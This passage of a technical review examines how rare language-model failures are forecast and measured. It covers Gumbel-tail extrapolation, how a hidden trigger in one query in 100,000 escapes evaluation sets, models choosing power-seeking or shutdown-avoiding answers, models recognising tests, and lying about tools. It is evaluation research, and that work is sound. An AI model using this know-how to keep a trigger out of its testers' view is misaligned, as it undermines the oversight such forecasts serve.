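The forecast is best suited to an implanted failure token whose probability the researcher sets for each query so that log S is exactly linear in the score, as in the example. A forecaster who knew that line exactly would get the right value at 1 in 100,000.

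Even then, the worst query's elicitation probability would vary, falling between 0.0006 and 0.026 in 90% of deployments of 100,000 queries. Because of this variation, a forecast that correctly gave the level that one query in n exceeds on average would still be too low about 63% of the time, since the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. If an unbiased method should be too low 63% of the time instead of 50%, the Gumbel-tail forecasts of Jones and colleagues lean even further towards overestimates.

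A real forecaster has to estimate the line from ten points, and economists have studied the resulting errors closely. They use nearly the same regression to measure how quickly the number of cities falls with population, or the number of fortunes with value. They regress the log of an item's rank on the log of its size. The Gumbel-tail fit becomes this regression if "size" means 1/(−log p), because the log of that quantity is the elicitation score.

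Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, showed that the regression gives too shallow a slope in small samples. The average relative error is approximately −(log k)²/(4k), where k is the number of points, or −13% for ten points. The slope's standard deviation across samples is √(2/k) times its true value, or 45% for ten points. When the slope is too shallow, the fitted share of queries falls too slowly as the score rises, so the forecast for a larger deployment is too high.

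The effect on the example can be calculated more exactly by regressing the score on log survival instead of the other way round. With ten points, the fitted score then rises 21% too fast on average as n grows. If 1,000 evaluation queries are used to forecast the worst of 100,000, the average forecast score corresponds to a probability of about 0.008, four times the true value of 0.002. Forecasts one standard deviation below and above the average would be about 0.0002 and 0.07. Jones and colleagues regress log survival on the score, which never gives a lower forecast from the same ten points, so their average forecast would be at least as high.

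Subtracting one half from each rank before taking its logarithm, as Gabaix and Ibragimov recommend, removes most of this bias. The highest score then counts as rank 0.5 and the second as 1.5. In the calculation above, this lowers the average forecast from 0.008 to 0.0017, slightly below the true value. They also describe a version that replaces the logarithm of the rank with a sum of fractions, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. When the line is exactly straight, regressing the score on this sum gives a slope that is correct on average.

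Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, simulated a closely related regression and found that the half-rank correction still leaves some bias when there are fewer than about 20 points. They derived a factor that removes the bias completely and depends only on the number of points. None of these corrections reduces the spread of forecasts across evaluation sets by much.

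The Hill estimator, the standard alternative, would reduce the spread. It averages how far the highest scores lie above the lowest of them. For ten points its standard deviation is about 32% instead of 45%, according to the large-sample formulas that Santos and Cajueiro give. But it puts more weight on the lower scores in the fit, which are the least likely to belong to the tail. In simulations where the straight line began only above a certain size and the sample included smaller values, every estimator was biased even in large samples, and the Hill estimator was worse than least squares. Fitting more than ten scores would also reduce the noise, but it carries the same risk because it may include queries from below the point where the line begins.

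The error bars that ordinary regression software reports are also unreliable, because the software treats the points as independent when each ranked score depends on the ones below it. In a simulation by Gabaix and Ibragimov with 50 points and a true slope of 1, the reported standard error was 0.024, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.185.

An upper limit on the implanted probabilities causes another error. Suppose the researcher implants no probability above 0.1. The line in the example reaches 0.1 at about 26 million queries, so even a forecaster who knew the line exactly would overestimate the worst query's probability in any larger deployment.

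### A trigger in one query out of 100,000

Suppose a trigger appears in one query in 100,000 and makes the model fail with probability 0.9. All other queries follow the straight line of the example, which might represent leaks. The true survival curve follows that line down to about 1 in 100,000, where p is near 0.002. It then stays almost flat until p reaches 0.9, because hardly any queries have a failure probability between those values. A forecast based on the curve at lower values of p contains no information about the flat part.

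An evaluation set of 1,000 queries misses the trigger 99% of the time. To separate the effect of missing it from the noise of a ten-point fit, we can assume that the forecaster recovers the background line exactly. With a threshold of 0.5, the forecast behaviour frequency is then 4 × 10⁻¹¹, the same as the background's. The true frequency is 1 in 100,000, about 240,000 times higher, so the log error is 5.4.

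In the other 1% of evaluation sets, the trigger is the highest of the ten scores. Its score of 2.25 is far above the next highest, about −2.63, and flattens the fitted slope from −5.68 to −0.35. The forecast behaviour frequency is then about 1 in 570, which is 175 times too high. This assumes the other nine scores lie at their expected positions on the background line. The table gives the calculated results for all three measures of risk in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

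| Measure | True value | Forecast if the trigger is missed | Forecast if the trigger is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour frequency above 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 24 billion | 1 in 570 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.9 in 63% of deployments, otherwise typically 0.003 | 0.002 | above 0.9999 |
| Aggregate risk | 60% on average | 1.3% | nearly 100% |

When the evaluation set does not include the trigger, the forecast is wrong by more than five orders of magnitude for behaviour frequency, by a factor of about 420 for worst-query risk in most deployments, and by a factor of 45 for aggregate risk. When the set includes the trigger, the worst-query forecast looks almost perfect in the deployments that contain a trigger, but the frequency forecast is still wrong by a factor of 175. A test that reported only worst-query risk would not reveal this frequency error.

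The arithmetic mean of the forecast frequencies over all evaluation sets is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1.7 times too high, even though 99% of the forecasts are far too low. Rare large overestimates account for almost all of the mean. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and reflects the typical forecast. Jones and colleagues average forecasts from many evaluation sets this way. For a hidden trigger, such averaging wouldn't help, because nearly all of the forecasts share the same error.

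Their rule for choosing cases would also affect the result. They aim to forecast a behaviour's frequency only when no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, because otherwise the tester has already found the failure. An experiment that followed this rule would discard the evaluation sets that caught the trigger, and every remaining forecast would be too low. If it kept all the sets and reported the arithmetic mean, the method would seem to overestimate slightly.

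In the sets that contain the trigger, most of the overestimate comes from the sample, not from the straight line. One triggered query among 1,000 is 100 times the true share, so even a simple count would be 100 times too high. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) forecast from such counts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold as 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of evaluation queries at or below that threshold. They say they don't rely on the limiting distributions of extreme value theory, so their experiment doesn't test the Gumbel-tail forecast.

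Angell and colleagues tried this on 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using 30% for evaluation and the rest as the deployment. It worked well, but the deployment was only about twice the size of the evaluation set. For the hidden trigger, the count would give no chance of exceeding 0.5 in 99% of evaluation sets, and near certainty for a large deployment in the other 1%. The arithmetic mean of its estimates of the behaviour frequency would still be exactly right, unlike that of the Gumbel-tail forecasts.

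The forecast also depends on how reliably the trigger fires, even when that should make no difference. If triggered queries fail with a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.9, the share of queries above 0.5 is still 1 in 100,000. But the trigger's score rises from 2.25 to 6.91, and the forecast frequency from a set that includes a triggered query rises from 1 in 570 to 1 in 330. If the trigger always fires, its score is infinite and the fit fails. Builders usually want a trigger that always fires, so a tester would have to decide in advance how to handle such queries.

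The log-normal baseline does even worse. It puts the frequency of exceeding 0.5 at less than 10⁻⁵⁰ whether or not the evaluation set includes the trigger, because one unusual score among 1,000 barely changes the mean and only moderately increases the standard deviation. The baseline therefore always errs in the same direction for this implant, while the direction of the Gumbel-tail error depends on what the evaluation set happens to contain.

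### What flood and weather records show about mixtures

A hidden trigger creates a mixture of two kinds of query, and hydrologists have long had the same problem with floods. Ordinary rain may cause the highest water level in most years and a rare type of storm the highest in a few. Totaro, Kuczera and Iacobellis (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit, identifiability and extrapolation*, study a model in which two independent processes each produce a random number of floods per year. The largest flood of the year stays below a level x with probability

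exp(−λ₁ exp(−x/θ₁) − λ₂ exp(−x/θ₂)),

where λ is the average number of floods per year from a process and θ is their average peak flow. At high enough levels, the process with the larger θ determines the risk, even if it produces few floods. On a plot where a Gumbel distribution would be a straight line, records containing both processes show a bend that hydrologists call a dog-leg.

A forecaster can see the bend only if the record includes both processes. Totaro and colleagues explain that if one process produced every annual maximum, the other cannot be identified from the data. An evaluation set that misses the trigger has the same problem. Its ten highest scores all come from the background and so lie close to a straight line, but this good fit is no evidence that the line continues. Totaro and colleagues likewise note that a good fit is necessary but not sufficient for choosing a model.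 They also quote other hydrologists who warn against extrapolating from small floods to large ones when different processes probably cause them.

*Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) shows how the effect of a rare component on the maximum depends on sample size. The common component's maxima follow the Gumbel pattern, and the rare component, the "impurity", has a heavier tail. If the impurity's share stays fixed as the sample grows, it eventually determines the distribution of the maximum, however small the share. If the share shrinks so fast that the expected number of draws from the impurity stays bounded, the maximum keeps the common component's Gumbel distribution. Between these cases, the limit can be a distribution outside the three classical families. When the impurity has an upper limit that grows with the sample, the maximum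 sometimes has no usable limiting distribution.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the trigger, whose score is so far above the background that a single triggered query determines the maximum. But the expected number of rare draws matters in the same way. It is 0.01 in the evaluation set and 1 in the deployment of 100,000 queries. The two sets come from the same source, as the forecast requires, but different components determine their worst queries.

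Fitting a mixture seems to be the natural remedy. *Bayesian Mixture Models for Heterogeneous Extremes* (Carcaiso, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) proposes one because a single extreme-value distribution can misjudge risk when the extremes come from several groups. *Mixture Gumbel models for extreme series including infrequent phenomena* (2018) tests a mixture on rainfall from 64 South Korean gauges, treating typhoon rain separately from other rain. The mixture described the data better than a single Gumbel distribution and about as well as the generalised extreme value distribution, a single formula that covers all three families. The paper calls for more robust ways to identify the underlying populations before anyone recommends mixture models.

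A forecaster who knows the trigger can estimate the failure rate separately for queries with and without it. If the forecaster doesn't know the trigger, even a more flexible model can't recover a component that is missing from the evaluation set.

Mixtures can also lead to overestimates. *Biases in estimating long-term recurrence intervals of extreme events* examines the pooling of wind or rainfall records from neighbouring sites, where even small differences between sites can push the fit towards the highest levels estimated for any one of them. An evaluation set that combines several kinds of query might produce a similar overestimate if every kind appears in the data, though the size of the effect would depend on how their scores are distributed.

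### The same small chance on every query

In the last case, every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. A researcher can create this behavior with a failure token or with a switch that makes a fresh draw for each request. The worst-query risk is 10⁻⁵ for a deployment of any size, but the aggregate risk grows with the number of queries and reaches 63% at 100,000 queries.

If the forecaster can read the exact probabilities, all ten scores are equal. The Gumbel-tail fit then has no solution, because the slope formula divides by the variation in the scores, which is zero. If the probabilities differ by tiny amounts, the fitted line is almost vertical and the forecast stays close to 10⁻⁵. The correct forecast for equal scores is the limit as those differences shrink. The log-normal baseline still works when the scores are equal, since a standard deviation of zero gives a forecast of exactly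 10⁻⁵.

Reading exact probabilities works for a failure token but not for a switch, because a switch leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. For a switch, or for any failure that can take many forms, the forecaster has to sample outputs and count failures. With 100 outputs per query, the smallest nonzero estimate is 0.01, so a query with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ gets an estimate that is either zero or at least a thousand times too high.

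An evaluation set of 1,000 queries with 100 outputs each produces one failure on average. The chance of no failures, which leaves every score infinite, is 37%, and the chance of exactly one is also 37%. The fit requires failures on ten different queries, and the chance of that is about one in nine million. With 10,000 queries the average rises to ten failures, so the fit is possible in just over half of the sets. In those sets, the ten highest estimates are nearly always all 0.01, and the only forecast consistent with them is 0.01 for a deployment of any size, which is a thousand times too high.

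Replacing the zeros with a small number lets the fit go ahead, but it can make the forecast far too high. Suppose a single unlucky output gives one query in 1,000 an estimate of 0.01, and the forecaster sets the others to 10⁻⁶. This artificial gap makes the fitted line rise so quickly that it puts the worst of 100,000 queries at about 0.8, which is 80,000 times the true value of 10⁻⁵.

The overestimate comes from selecting the highest estimates. Each query's estimate, failures divided by outputs, has an expected value of 10⁻⁵, so the average over all 1,000 queries is unbiased. But the ten highest estimates belong to queries that happened to fail, and the forecast uses them as if they were those queries' true failure rates. The same selection affects forecasts of smoothly graded failures when there are too few outputs to measure the top queries well.

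Jones and colleagues had the problem of zeros when they sampled outputs instead of calculating probabilities. If fewer than ten queries had failed after 100 outputs each, they increased the number to 500 per query. They could not use the log-normal baseline in that experiment, because it needs a score for every query and too many estimates were zero. For the uniform failure, the smallest non-zero estimate from 500 outputs would be 0.002, which is still 200 times the true rate.

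Jones and colleagues suggest making their forecast with importance sampling, which can estimate small probabilities from fewer outputs. It needs access to the model's probabilities, so it would not help with a switch. Drawing fresh outputs from the ten queries that looked most dangerous is a simpler check that works for either construction. In 1,000 new outputs, a query with a true failure probability of 0.01 would fail about ten times, while one with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would have a 99% chance of not failing at all.

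## Forecasts checked against larger sets of queries

Nobody knows in advance how the risk of a natural failure rises from ordinary queries to the worst ones, so to check a forecast of such a failure, researchers have to measure a much larger set of queries than the forecast used. Jones and colleagues did this for the Gumbel-tail forecast. Two later studies compare other kinds of estimate with larger samples, one using nonsense prompts and the other real ChatGPT conversations.

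### The pools of queries

Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that complies with harmful requests to write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, giving it the same instruction for every query on a subject. They discarded any query that already contained the key word of the answer, because a real attacker would not know it yet. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

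They used three stand-ins for harm:

- A fixed output is one particular sentence containing harmful information. One pass through the model gives its probability, which is usually tiny because the same information can be worded in many ways.
- A keyword is the most informative word of that sentence. Its probability, given the query and the earlier words of the sentence, is larger and just as cheap to calculate. It represents an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.
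- Repeated sampling measures how many of a query's sampled answers contain the keyword anywhere. This comes closest to real misuse but takes hundreds of outputs per query.

The researchers tested forecasts of worst-query risk by splitting each pool of queries into as many separate pairs of sets as it would hold. Each pair had an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. A pool of 100,000 queries gives about nine pairs when the deployment set has 10,000 queries, but only one when it has 50,000 or more. The results for the largest deployments therefore come from at most 76 forecasts, one for each combination of subject and model.

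A separate experiment covered misaligned actions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its queries were about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a task such as sales or medical advice. Under each prompt, the model answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying its weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

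### The size of the errors

The table gives the mean log error of each method, averaged over the sizes of the evaluation and deployment sets.

| Quantity | What the probability measures | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed output | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Aggregate risk | Fixed output | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Worst-query risk | Misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
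| Behaviour frequency | Misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the worst query, the mean error of 1.67 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of about 47. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, so the typical forecast was better than the mean suggests. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

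Larger evaluation sets made the Gumbel-tail forecast much more accurate. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, its error fell from 2.15 to 1.29 as the evaluation set grew from 100 queries to 1,000. The baseline's error fell only from 2.10 to 2.03, though it was slightly more accurate than the Gumbel-tail forecast with 100 queries.

A larger evaluation set also shortens the extrapolation, but this does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. The error was 2.15 when extrapolating from 100 queries to 10,000 and 1.21 from 1,000 to 90,000, although the factor was roughly 100 in both cases. Jones and colleagues suggest that a larger set reaches further into the extreme tail. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of 100 queries but the top 1% of 1,000, where a straight line is more likely to fit.

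Some of the remaining error would exist even if the line were perfectly straight. In the earlier example, noise in the ten-point fit alone typically shifted the forecast by about an order of magnitude, so errors near 1.3 are not by themselves evidence that the tail bends.

The low error for behaviour frequency needs a different caution, because the true values that could be scored covered a narrow range. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only where the true frequency was below 1 in m, where m is the size of the evaluation set. The smallest nonzero frequency that can be measured in a pool of 100,000 queries is 1 in 100,000. With m at 1,000, every true frequency that could be scored therefore lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The Gumbel-tail forecast had an average log error of 0.76, whereas always guessing 1 in 10,000 would never give an error above 1 and would average 0.5 if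 the true values were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

This guess requires knowing the size of the pool, which has no equivalent in a real deployment, so the comparison does not show that the forecast is useless. But when the true value can vary by only two orders of magnitude, an error below 1 is weak evidence of skill. The gap between the two methods is more informative, since the log-normal baseline was wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on the same cases. Its error was that large because a moderate underestimate of the highest probabilities leads to an extreme underestimate of how many queries cross a threshold.

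Jones and colleagues also averaged the logarithms of the forecasts from 1,000 randomly drawn evaluation sets. This cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the set. A developer with one evaluation set cannot remove this sampling error the same way, because the averaging used 1,000 sets of 1,000 queries, which together cover practically the whole pool.

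For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing from the pool with replacement. The error rose slowly, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. Beyond 100,000 queries, however, the simulated true risk is slightly too low, because redrawing can't produce a query more dangerous than the worst one in the pool.

The errors for misaligned answers are tiny mostly because those answers have high probabilities. If the forecast and the truth both lie between 0.5 and 1, the log error cannot exceed 0.3. On the harder questions, where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into one score, the two methods performed about equally well.

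### Sampled answers instead of a fixed sentence

A forecast that works for one sentence might not work for harm in general. Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries per case. They excluded any subject on which a query reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 in a short preliminary test.

For the worst query, the forecasts had a mean absolute log error of 0.172 according to the paper's main text and 0.12 according to its appendix. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast, without extrapolating, gave a log error of 0.47. The extrapolation therefore captured much of the rise in the highest probability between the two sets.

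In some cases the highest probability was below 0.5 in evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment. The forecast predicted this crossing in 75% of these cases. A developer would also need to know how often it predicts a crossing that doesn't happen, since a method that always predicted one would score 100%.

For behaviour frequency, the log error was 0.76, close to the result for keywords. This is the best evidence that the method does not depend on a fixed sentence, though it comes from one model and deployments of at most 10,000 queries. An answer still counted as harmful if it contained a particular word, and such an answer can be useless to an attacker.

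### Which way the forecasts err

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time for fixed outputs and 24% of the time on single questions about misaligned actions. Both figures are far below the 63% calculated earlier for a forecaster who knows the line exactly, so these forecasts clearly tend to be too high. The log-normal baseline's forecasts were too low 72% of the time for fixed outputs, so they tend to be too low.

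The forecasts tended more toward overestimation the further they extrapolated. On the questions about misaligned actions, forecasts from 100 system prompts were too low 27% of the time for a deployment of 10,000 and 17% of the time for one of 90,000. Jones and colleagues noticed the same trend in an experiment on automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. Those forecasts slightly overestimated the highest elicitation probability, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

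In that experiment, a tester with a fixed budget chose between many queries from a cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 10 to 100 times fewer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. An overestimate that grows with the length of the extrapolation would bias the choice toward the cheaper model, because its forecast always extrapolates further.

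The ten-point fit explains at least part of the tendency to overestimate. As calculated earlier, it tends to make the slope too shallow, which affects the forecast more the further it extrapolates. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* reaches the same conclusion by splitting the forecast error into its parts. It finds a built-in tendency to overestimate in the typical case, and an error in the opposite direction when the evaluation set misses a rare group of queries on which the model often fails, as with the hidden trigger. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also warns about this second error for rare kinds of task.

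The experiments of Jones and colleagues were unlikely to expose that error, because each pool came from a single instruction to a single model and so probably contained few queries of a radically different kind. The results support the view that forecasts tend to be too high for failures that grow gradually across similar queries. They do not provide a safety margin, because about a third of the forecasts for fixed outputs were still too low, and that share does not show by how much. If the low forecasts were concentrated in a few subjects, drawing a new evaluation set would not have corrected them.

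### What a larger pool cannot settle

Part of the measured error comes from chance differences between deployments, not the forecast. In the earlier example, a forecaster who knew the line exactly would still have a mean log error of about 0.4 for a deployment of 100,000 queries. At the largest deployment sizes, each pool supplied only one deployment.

The forecasts also extrapolated over a modest range. None predicted failures for a set of queries more than about three orders of magnitude larger than the one it was based on. For the worst-query forecasts from 1,000 queries, which were more accurate than those from 100, the range was less than two orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues used a 30/70 split, so their larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one. A developer who tests thousands of queries and then serves billions has to extrapolate over about six orders of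 magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but a pool of 100,000 queries is too small to test this.

Both sets of queries came from the same source, so the experiments measure the effect of using more queries but not the effect of using queries from a different source.

### Steering towards the failure instead of extrapolating

A researcher can avoid extrapolating by moving step by step towards queries that cause the failure and tracking how improbable each step is. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called RARETRAP, which needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

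RARETRAP first defines a distribution of prompts. A program draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens, using the token representations of a reference language model. The result is usually a meaningless string in several scripts. RARETRAP studies two kinds of failure that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. The open models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt was the only source of randomness.

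One test estimated how often a random prompt leads the open model OLMo-3-7B to write an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. Of 1,000 random prompts, the 100 with the longest answers all produced at least 479 tokens. The program made small changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer also passed 479 tokens, until it again had 1,000 prompts. The top tenth of this second group passed 992 tokens. After another round of changes, 38.5% of the third group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.00385, and the test took 2,800 model calls.

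Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, two for each failure, and ran RARETRAP five times per case. In every case, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates in these comparisons. They also note that ties, such as many answers of equal length, can bias the estimates.

The method has little advantage over direct sampling at failure rates that direct sampling can check. At a failure probability of 0.00385, 2,800 random prompts should produce about 11 failures, enough for a rough estimate. The advantage should be greater for results like that for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose estimated chance of passing 6,000 tokens at medium reasoning effort was 0.00023. Direct sampling with the same 3,700 calls should produce less than one failure on average. But Eshra and colleagues say their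 study does not validate estimates substantially below the range they compared.

The estimates also depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a 20,000-token answer was 0.545 when the model's own token representations defined the prompt distribution and 0.0093 when a small Qwen model's representations defined it. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often people will encounter the failures in practice.

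### Forecasts compared with rates after release

OpenAI has tested forecasts against actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast, made without fitting or extrapolating a curve. After release, the same grading model measures the rate in real conversations with the new model.

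The main test examined GPT-5.4 and used earlier conversations with GPT-5.2. The table gives rates per 100,000 answers for five of the 20 categories. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release | Measured for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
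| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Across all 20 categories, the mean log error works out to about 0.24, or a factor of 1.7. For three releases combined, the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. These errors are much smaller than those of Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier because most of the failures were common enough to count directly.

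For GPT-5.4, 12 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one matched the measured rate. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time, so the count alone is poor evidence of bias. But the forecasts were also too low on average. The geometric mean of forecast divided by measured rate is 0.68, or 0.78 without calculator hacking.

A much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate stays where it was for the previous model, did about as well overall as simulation. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would do better. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not better. Its advantage appeared where rates changed, and it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

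The timing of the forecasts and corrections affects how strong the evidence from this comparison is. The team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the rival forecasts. In one, a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7, which made simulation look better than it was. The corrections weakened the evidence that simulation beats OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts, and the team no longer treats that result as confirmatory.

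The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Chance cannot explain an error this large, because the actual rate of 35 per 100,000 corresponds to around 70 cases in about 200,000 conversations, and the forecast to about three. When the team repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4 itself, most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. The team suspects the main problem was the simulation's sampling system, which differed from the live product's and has since been changed. They calculate that with a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

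Williams and colleagues also replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For fairly common failures, then, a moderate change in the queries reduced accuracy less than an unrealistic test environment did. The team cautions that this result may not hold when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools, but it provides some of the evidence on changing queries that the experiments of Jones and colleagues lack.

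Using real conversations also reduced the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional tests. The measured rates still depend on the grader. If it misses a kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate will match, but both will be too low.

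The method becomes less precise as failures become rarer. The forecast for extremist content corresponds to only about two cases in the simulation, and OpenAI states that the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour requires even more cases. The team assumed that its search would reliably notice one that appeared at least ten times, which in about 700,000 conversations meant a rate of roughly 1 in 35,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. For such failures, Williams and colleagues propose oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but they have not yet tested this.

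## Estimates checked by very large samples from small transformers

Researchers can count failures as rare as one in a billion if the model is small enough. None of the query pools described so far is large enough to measure a rate that low. Wu and Hilton counted such failures in October 2024 with transformers of one, two and four layers. Parulekar and Liu have since used the same counts to test a new method and a new way of scoring.

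### A rare token in place of a failure

Wu and Hilton did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation that hopes to use such estimates against worst-case behaviour by AI, including deception, according to its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The test is to estimate how often a model outputs a rare token, a harmless stand-in for a failure, when given random inputs. The models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and always output the one with the highest logit.

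The inputs come from eight distributions that resemble material such as hexadecimal code, English and Spanish. Each distribution draws every input token independently, so the exact probability of any input is easy to calculate. Since each input either always produces a given output token or never does, that token's rate equals its behaviour frequency at any threshold. For the same reason, every elicitation score would be infinite and the Gumbel-tail forecast would fail.

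The reference rates come from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. For each distribution, the test uses 256 tokens chosen at random from those with reference rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method may use 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, direct sampling has a 52% chance of missing a token with a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a more than 99% chance of missing one with a rate of 1 in 10 million.

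The lowest reference rates are imprecise because they are based on few occurrences: for the one-layer model, 480 of the 2,048 tokens were counted fewer than 20 times. Some of these tokens probably entered the test only because they happened to appear more often than expected from their true rates, so the lowest reference rates are slightly too high on average. This noise is small compared with the errors of the estimation methods.

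### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare token more likely. To correct for this, each input that produces the token is weighted by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose one draw in ten from the new distribution produces the token, and each of those inputs is ten million times more likely under the new distribution than under the original. The estimated rate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁸.

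Wu and Hilton tested two ways of building the new distribution. One, independent-token search, adjusts each position in the input separately. The model's gradients measure how the logits respond to small changes in the input, and the method uses them to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the rare token's logit. It multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T), where s is this estimate and T is a temperature, then draws new inputs and updates the estimates. A low temperature concentrates the search on the most promising tokens but may miss other ways to produce the output.

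The other method, Metropolis–Hastings search, can account for combinations of tokens. It starts from one input and repeatedly proposes a change, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that makes the search visit inputs in proportion to their original probability times e^(L/T), where L is the rare token's logit. The proportionality constant is unknown, so the method must estimate it too.

Importance sampling is unbiased in principle if the new distribution covers every input that produces the token. But an unbiased estimator can still be wrong in nearly every run. For example, it could return zero in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a thousand times the true rate in the other. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, both search methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them.

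An estimate of zero from a failed search is less informative than a zero from direct sampling. If 65,536 random inputs never produced the token, the 3/N rule would put its rate below about 1 in 22,000. A failed search gives no such limit, because it may rarely reach the inputs that produce the token.

### Extrapolating from the model's activations

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that examining a model's internals is more promising than treating it as a black box. He gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search guided by gradients could miss such a trigger if partial versions of it did not affect the output.

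Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input. It records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token. The main example is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes its logits.
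2. Whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that the components are uncorrelated and vary equally.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that makes the model output the rare token, and take its direction.
4. Split each recorded activation vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activation vectors, and take the share that produce the rare token.

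With 65,536 inputs, QLD creates about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as there were inputs in the reference count. When the logits are linear in the activations, the values of a that give the token the highest logit for a given b form a single interval, so QLD can count the successes by sorting the values of a instead of checking every combination.

QLD's weakness is that its last step treats a and b as independent. Whitening removes correlation but not every kind of dependence. For instance, a large a might occur only with a b that favours some other token. QLD would also pair that a with ordinary values of b, and so count successes that no real input could produce. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

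### The first comparison and its correction for zeros

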